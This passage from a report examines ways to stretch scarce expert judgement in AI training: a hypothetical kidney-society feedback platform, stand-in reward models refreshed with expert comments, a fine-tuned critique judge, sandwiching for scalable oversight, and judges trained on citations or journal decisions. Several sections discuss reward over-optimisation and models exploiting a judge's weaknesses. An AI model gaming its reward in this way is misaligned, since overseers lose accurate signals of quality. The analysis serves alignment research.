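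Funding and ownership matter too. SciArena received support from Google and from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and named both in its paper. Some researchers would refuse to help either one, but they could find out who had supported the project. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards. Ownership can also change. People who corrected Elicit's answers in 2022 were helping a non-profit's project, and Ought's *Elicit* now describes it as an independent public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. Ought had said in 2022 that it might launch more commercial products, but a user who clicked a thumbs-down in March might never have seen that.

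Leading scientists have particular reason to worry about open data because their questions may reveal what they are working on. A rival laboratory that saw a famous biologist's series of searches about one protein could infer what the biologist plans to do next. Delaying publication of the questions for a year or two would help, as would letting users keep some private.

The other remedy is to give the community control. A scientific society could own the data, name the funders and let an elected board decide who may use it. In 2025 a programmer urged others to delete their Stack Overflow accounts, objecting that people with no stake in a community could moderate its questions. Researchers might likewise object to a company setting the rules for judging their field. But elected boards are slow, and a developer that wants data before its next model is ready may not wait.

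### A design for kidney research

Suppose a kidney society ran a tool that answered questions about published research on rare inflammatory kidney diseases and held no patient records. To avoid SciArena's difficulty, it would normally give one answer from the best available model and only occasionally show two. Members would verify their identity through the society and decide separately whether developers could use their judgements for testing and for training. The figures below are guesses to show the scale.

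| Part of the design | Estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| People working on these diseases | 2,000 |
| Regular users | 300 |
| Questions, at 30 each | 9,000 |
| Quick judgements, on a third of the questions | 3,000 |
| Time for quick judgements, at one minute each | 50 hours |
| Questions selected for careful review | 150 |
| Careful verdicts, at three for each question | 450 |
| Time for careful verdicts, at 40 minutes each | 300 hours |

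If 100 of the regular users agreed to do careful reviews, each would spend three hours a year giving four or five verdicts. Most journal reviewers already give more time than that without pay.

How the society chooses the 150 questions matters more than how many it chooses. If it took only questions on which users disagreed, it would miss errors they all made, such as trusting the guideline when the patient needs a biopsy first. So it should take perhaps 100 questions on which users disagreed and a random 50 on which they all agreed.

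The platform should also show researchers how its AI tool describes their own papers, which is probably the best way to get top experts' judgement on the subjects they know best. A researcher who ran a clinical trial has little use for a summary of it, but she has a strong reason to correct one that 300 colleagues may read. She might need only five minutes to point out that the trial excluded patients with a particular form of the disease.

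But authors have an interest in making their own work look good. The society should therefore ask them only about facts, such as which patients a trial excluded or what dose it used, and let other specialists judge how convincing the trial is.

Top experts would still be scarce. If six of the 20 most trusted doctors joined the reviewers and each gave the usual four or five verdicts, they would cover about 27 of the 150 questions. Their reviews would take 18 hours in total, which a lab could buy for $18,000 at $1,000 an hour. If those six would accept that rate, the lab should simply pay them.

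The platform would be expensive if verdicts were its only product. Suppose software, computing and an editor cost $500,000 a year. Each careful verdict would then cost about $1,100, compared with $167 for 40 minutes of a specialist's time at $250 an hour. Sharing the software among ten fields might raise the total cost to $1 million and the number of verdicts to 4,500, or about $220 each. The design makes sense mainly if researchers want the tool enough to justify most of its cost.

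A six-month pilot could test that. The society would count how many of the 20 most trusted doctors came back after their first week, and how many corrected a description of their own work. It could also compare quick judgements with careful verdicts on the same questions. If experts overturned ten of the 25 unanimous judgements in the random sample, developers would know not to train on the other quick judgements.

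## Making a few expert judgements go further

Even the imagined kidney platform would get only about 27 careful verdicts a year from the most trusted doctors. That shortage would matter less if each verdict could improve more of the feedback used to train AI. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, but most of them also give the few experts more influence, which can spread their mistakes further.

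### Going back to the expert during training

Too much training against a reward model raises its scores while making the answers worse, which is called over-optimisation. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, dealt with it by returning to the expert for fresh comments:

1. The developer trains the model against a stand-in reward, which comes from a second language model with instructions for grading.
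2. Every 50 training steps, the expert scores about 100 new answers. If her scores have clearly fallen, the developer stops.
3. The expert comments on answers from the latest version of the model.
4. The developer uses her comments to update the stand-in, then resumes training.

The developer can update the stand-in by turning the expert's comments into a rubric and adding it to the stand-in's instructions. The other way is to fine-tune the stand-in, which means training it further until it reproduces the expert's comments and scores. The fine-tuned stand-ins were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of watching for a fall.

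The experiments used AI models in place of human experts. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert while a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write 1,000-word stories. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert while Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for an AI safety proposal. In both, the expert was much stronger than the model in training.

Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that improvement each cheaper method recovered.

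| Stand-in reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics from the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more comments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics took little effort but helped only to a limited extent. For research plans they did no better than the original instructions, and for stories nearly all the gain came in the first round. Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed thousands of comments. When trained on only a few, the model standing in for the expert agreed with the expert less than it had before training.

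The comments were more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a stand-in to judge stories on scores alone, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. A stand-in trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both. This makes sense because a low score only marks an answer as bad, while in a comment the expert can explain what is wrong with it, for example that the trial left out patients like this one.

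### What the savings would mean for human experts

Training directly on the expert's scores took roughly 150,000 samples for stories, so a twentyfold saving leaves about 7,500. If a human expert needed half an hour to read each answer and write a useful comment, the work would take 3,750 hours. If each expert worked two hours a week for 50 weeks, it would take 38 experts instead of 750. At $1,000 an hour, they would cost $3.75 million, which a leading lab could afford.

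This could make it feasible to use top experts in a large field such as software engineering, but it would not be enough for the rare kidney disease, which has perhaps fewer than 20 top experts.

Timing is another problem. Even the lightest fine-tuning version needed 1,500 new comments for each update. The 38 experts would take about ten weeks to write them, and training would have to pause in the meantime. The method therefore needs experts who can respond quickly, and top experts are usually too busy for that.

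The savings might also be smaller with human experts. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points, but they all came from one model with the same instructions. Human experts may contradict one another, as the researchers in TASTE did, and the stand-in would have to learn from all of them. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a model as the expert is a simplification. They also tried only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

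The experiment measured success against the expert's own scores, so it could not detect the expert's mistakes. The instructions for grading stories told Opus 4.1 that it generally disliked clichés and explicit philosophical musings. If it had missed some other fault in every story, the trained model could have kept that fault and still achieved 100% recovery. If the number of human comments needed fell twentyfold, each comment, mistaken or not, would have the effect of about 20.

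### A judge trained on one person's ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* needed far fewer expert judgements. Emery Cooper and her colleagues had rated critiques of philosophical and other arguments, and the paper used these rated critiques to fine-tune a model, Qwen 3.6-27B. One training set contained 343 critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating that many would take one person 29 to 86 hours, or about one to two working weeks.

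The judge model reads a text and a critique and gives a digit from 0 to 9. Its final rating is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Training shifts probability towards digits near the expert's rating. Experts only need to give a number, which takes much less time than writing out their reasoning.

To measure error, the researchers compare critiques of the same text in pairs. The error is zero if the judge ranks the pair in the same order as the expert. Otherwise, it is the difference between the expert's two scores, so misranking critiques scored 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7. On one of five test sets, training reduced the average error from 0.1106 to 0.0758. Longer training on only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.0532, less than half the original figure.

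The clearest improvement was on worthless critiques, meaning those the expert had scored at 0.1 or less. Before training, the judge gave 29% of the 58 worthless model-written critiques in a test set a score of 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of them that high. The share for 42 worthless critiques written by people also fell, from 10% to zero. Lowering all its scores could have produced the same result, but that alone would not have improved the judge's ranking of the critiques.

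The 29% probably overstates how often the untrained model would make this mistake elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues used AI judges to choose some of the model-written critiques in the collection, including ones the judges had wrongly rated highly.

A judge could also score well by recognising who wrote a critique rather than by assessing its quality, because Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in the collection are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers themselves are almost always strong. The judge's developers tested for this by rewording the critiques, and the improvement remained. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first, but longer training improved them on the one test set where the developers tried it. These are good signs, though a judge could still rely on some superficial feature that survives rewording.

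A bigger test would be to train another model to write critiques that the judge scores highly. The researchers have not done this, and they expect exploitation to be a major problem because "there's probably a lot of ways to exploit weaknesses in the judge". Ye and Benton's results give them good reason to worry, since this judge also learned from scores without comments. The judge may be useful for ranking existing critiques but a poor source of rewards.

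Training the judge still requires a top expert, because the judge depends on the quality of the ratings it learns from. This gives Cooper, as the main rater, a great deal of influence. She checked the ratings where she and the strongest AI judges disagreed most, which is a sensible way to catch slips. But this check can't catch a mistake that she and the AI judges both make, and the trained judge could repeat it every time it rates a critique.

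Experts can also guide a judge without fine-tuning. Cooper and colleagues report that a model gives fairly accurate ratings when it is shown the rubric and three rated critiques of a text, then asked to rate a fourth. A kidney specialist might similarly rate three answers about the biopsy and leave a model to rate the next thousand. The three examples would need to include the mistake that matters most, since the model might otherwise give a high rating to a fluent answer that follows the guideline.

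### Testing helpers against hidden verdicts

Experts can also check a method of judging instead of supplying the training data. In sandwiching, non-experts judge difficult answers with help from AI. Researchers keep experts' verdicts on the same answers hidden until the end, then compare the two sets. If the verdicts match closely enough, a developer can use the same procedure on many more questions.

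The name "sandwiching" refers to a model whose ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. Ye and Benton trace the approach to Cotra's 2021 forum post *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* and to Bowman and colleagues' 2022 paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The aim was to prepare for models that people can no longer supervise unaided. Researchers can practise on questions that experts can still answer, because they can use the experts' hidden verdicts to detect a procedure that doesn't work.

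Ye and Benton call their experiments sandwiched, but language models filled every role. The experiments also used the expert's verdicts throughout training, so they tested how to save expert time, not whether people can do without experts. The fact-checking experiment by Huang and colleagues is closer to the original idea because AI checkers helped people judge hidden claims, but those people were already specialists. Neither study shows whether lay people with AI help can match a field's best judges.

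Sandwiching needs so few expert verdicts that top experts could supply them. If non-experts with help agreed with the experts on 80% of 400 questions, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. At 40 minutes each, 400 verdicts would take 267 hours, or about 13 hours from each of 20 doctors. Paying them $1,000 an hour would cost a lab less than $300,000.

The choice of experts would matter a great deal. Suppose some nurses, with AI help, notice that the kidney trial excluded patients like the woman in the example, and recommend a biopsy. The researchers would mark the nurses right if the hidden verdicts came from the woman who ran the trial, but if they came from ordinary kidney doctors who trusted the guideline, the researchers would mark the nurses wrong and might abandon a procedure that worked. So this approach still needs top experts, though only for a few hundred answers.

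### Citations as ready-made judgements

Scientists already leave a public record of which work they find useful when they cite papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in place of paid ratings. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date, and treated the paper with significantly more citations in each pair as the better one. Experts would have needed about 12,000 hours to make that many comparisons, even at one minute a pair.

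The researchers trained models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and predict which had more citations. They showed each test pair twice, in both orders, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% without this training. The 1.1-point difference between GPT-5.4 and the trained Qwen3 model could be luck.

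The trained judge was also 83.1% accurate on papers from after its training period. When shown two conference submissions, it identified the one with higher review scores 88.5% of the time. It kept its advantage over the untrained model in a test that matched papers by author and institution, so it had not simply learned to recognise famous laboratories.

These are impressive results for a method that needs no work from experts. But it counts every citation equally, whether it comes from the field's leading scientist or from a student who copied it from another paper's references. The judge was also 86.3% accurate at predicting which papers attracted more attention online. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that its judgement generalises, but it could equally mean that the judge has learned what attracts attention.

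Citations are an especially poor guide when a popular result is wrong or doesn't apply. The kidney trial and the guideline based on it would both get many citations. A short letter pointing out which patients the trial excluded might get very few, even if it mattered more to the woman deciding about a biopsy. A judge that sees only titles and abstracts might miss the problem.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first and that citations have other biases. The record also omits projects that nobody carried out, so it cannot be used to tell which would have succeeded.

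They then used a smaller version of the judge to train models to propose research. Each model wrote several ideas in response to an existing paper, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. After training, a panel of three language models preferred the larger model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

Much of that improvement would have happened without citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment shows only that other language models rated their likely impact higher.

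### Learning from journals' decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations take years to build up and partly reflect a journal's prestige and an author's connections. Someone deciding whether to pursue an idea has no citations to look at. Gong and colleagues trained models on journals' decisions instead.

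Their models read a short description of a study's question and theory, without its methods or results, and predicted which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers gave the same task to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Training the best model took about an hour on a single graphics chip.

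The test counted the actual journal as the correct answer, and the model had trained on 4,479 examples of where papers ended up, so its result doesn't show that it has better judgement than the editors. Editors also normally read the whole paper, which may be an excellent study of a dull question. Each description received only about three expert ratings, too few for a majority vote to cancel out much random error.

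Journals' decisions include judgements from people who might refuse a vendor's offer. Leading scientists edit and review for journals as part of their careers, much as they might use a research-community platform. But those decisions also reflect everyone else's judgements. Gong and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance, and that seniority doesn't improve agreement. They argue that thousands of these noisy judgements still produce a consistent ranking.

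That is plausible where the errors are random, but a prejudice that most editors share would remain in the record, and the model would learn it. The prejudice could even grow stronger if scientists used the model to choose projects, because journals would then receive more of the kind of work it favours, and their later decisions would be used to train the next version.

### Choosing whom to ask

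When a developer has several raters, it can make better use of them by sending each question to the person who knows most about it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this idea with four simulated raters, each an expert on a different part of a task. They added a term for expertise to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (r_A − r_B)))

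Here k is the rater's expertise on that comparison. If A is one point better, a rater picks it 50% of the time with a k of 0, 73% with a k of 1, and 95% with a k of 3.

The raters compared attempts at two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. Sending each comparison to the rater with the highest k, instead of to a random one, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 for walking and from 396 to 756 for balancing. The improvement in walking was fairly consistent, but results for balancing varied widely over the five runs.

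The simulation gave the training program the correct value of k for every rater and comparison, which no developer would know. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating expertise from how much a person's answers vary on similar questions. This would help identify careless raters, but it would also rate a kidney doctor as highly expert just for always following the guideline. Publication records and questions with known answers would be better guides to expertise, although neither is reliable enough to find the best expert on every question.

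The formula also assumes that people who lack expertise guess at random, so it leaves out shared errors such as the doctors' trust in the guideline. Choosing the right rater may therefore matter more in real work than in this simulation.

Some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by asking raters to compare similar attempts. This helped slightly with walking but made balancing worse, perhaps because the attempts were too alike to teach the model much. A developer advising patients can't always avoid such questions. If the woman with kidney disease were pregnant, the best kidney doctor and the best obstetrician might have to answer together.

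It is less clear how to choose the questions. Ye and Benton tried selecting the samples on which the stand-in was least consistent, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method improved the stand-in more than choosing at random. They selected only a handful of examples to include in the stand-in's instructions, so the result may not apply to larger training sets.

Sending questions to the best available rater reduces mistakes overall, but it leaves most of her answers unchecked. A developer could ask a second expert to judge a random sample of the same questions without seeing her answers. If the first expert were wrong on 5% of questions, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of her mistakes more than 99% of the time. If she were wrong on 1%, the sample would contain none of her mistakes 37% of the time. The second expert should preferably come from a different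 research group, because two doctors who worked on the same trial may have overlooked the same thing.
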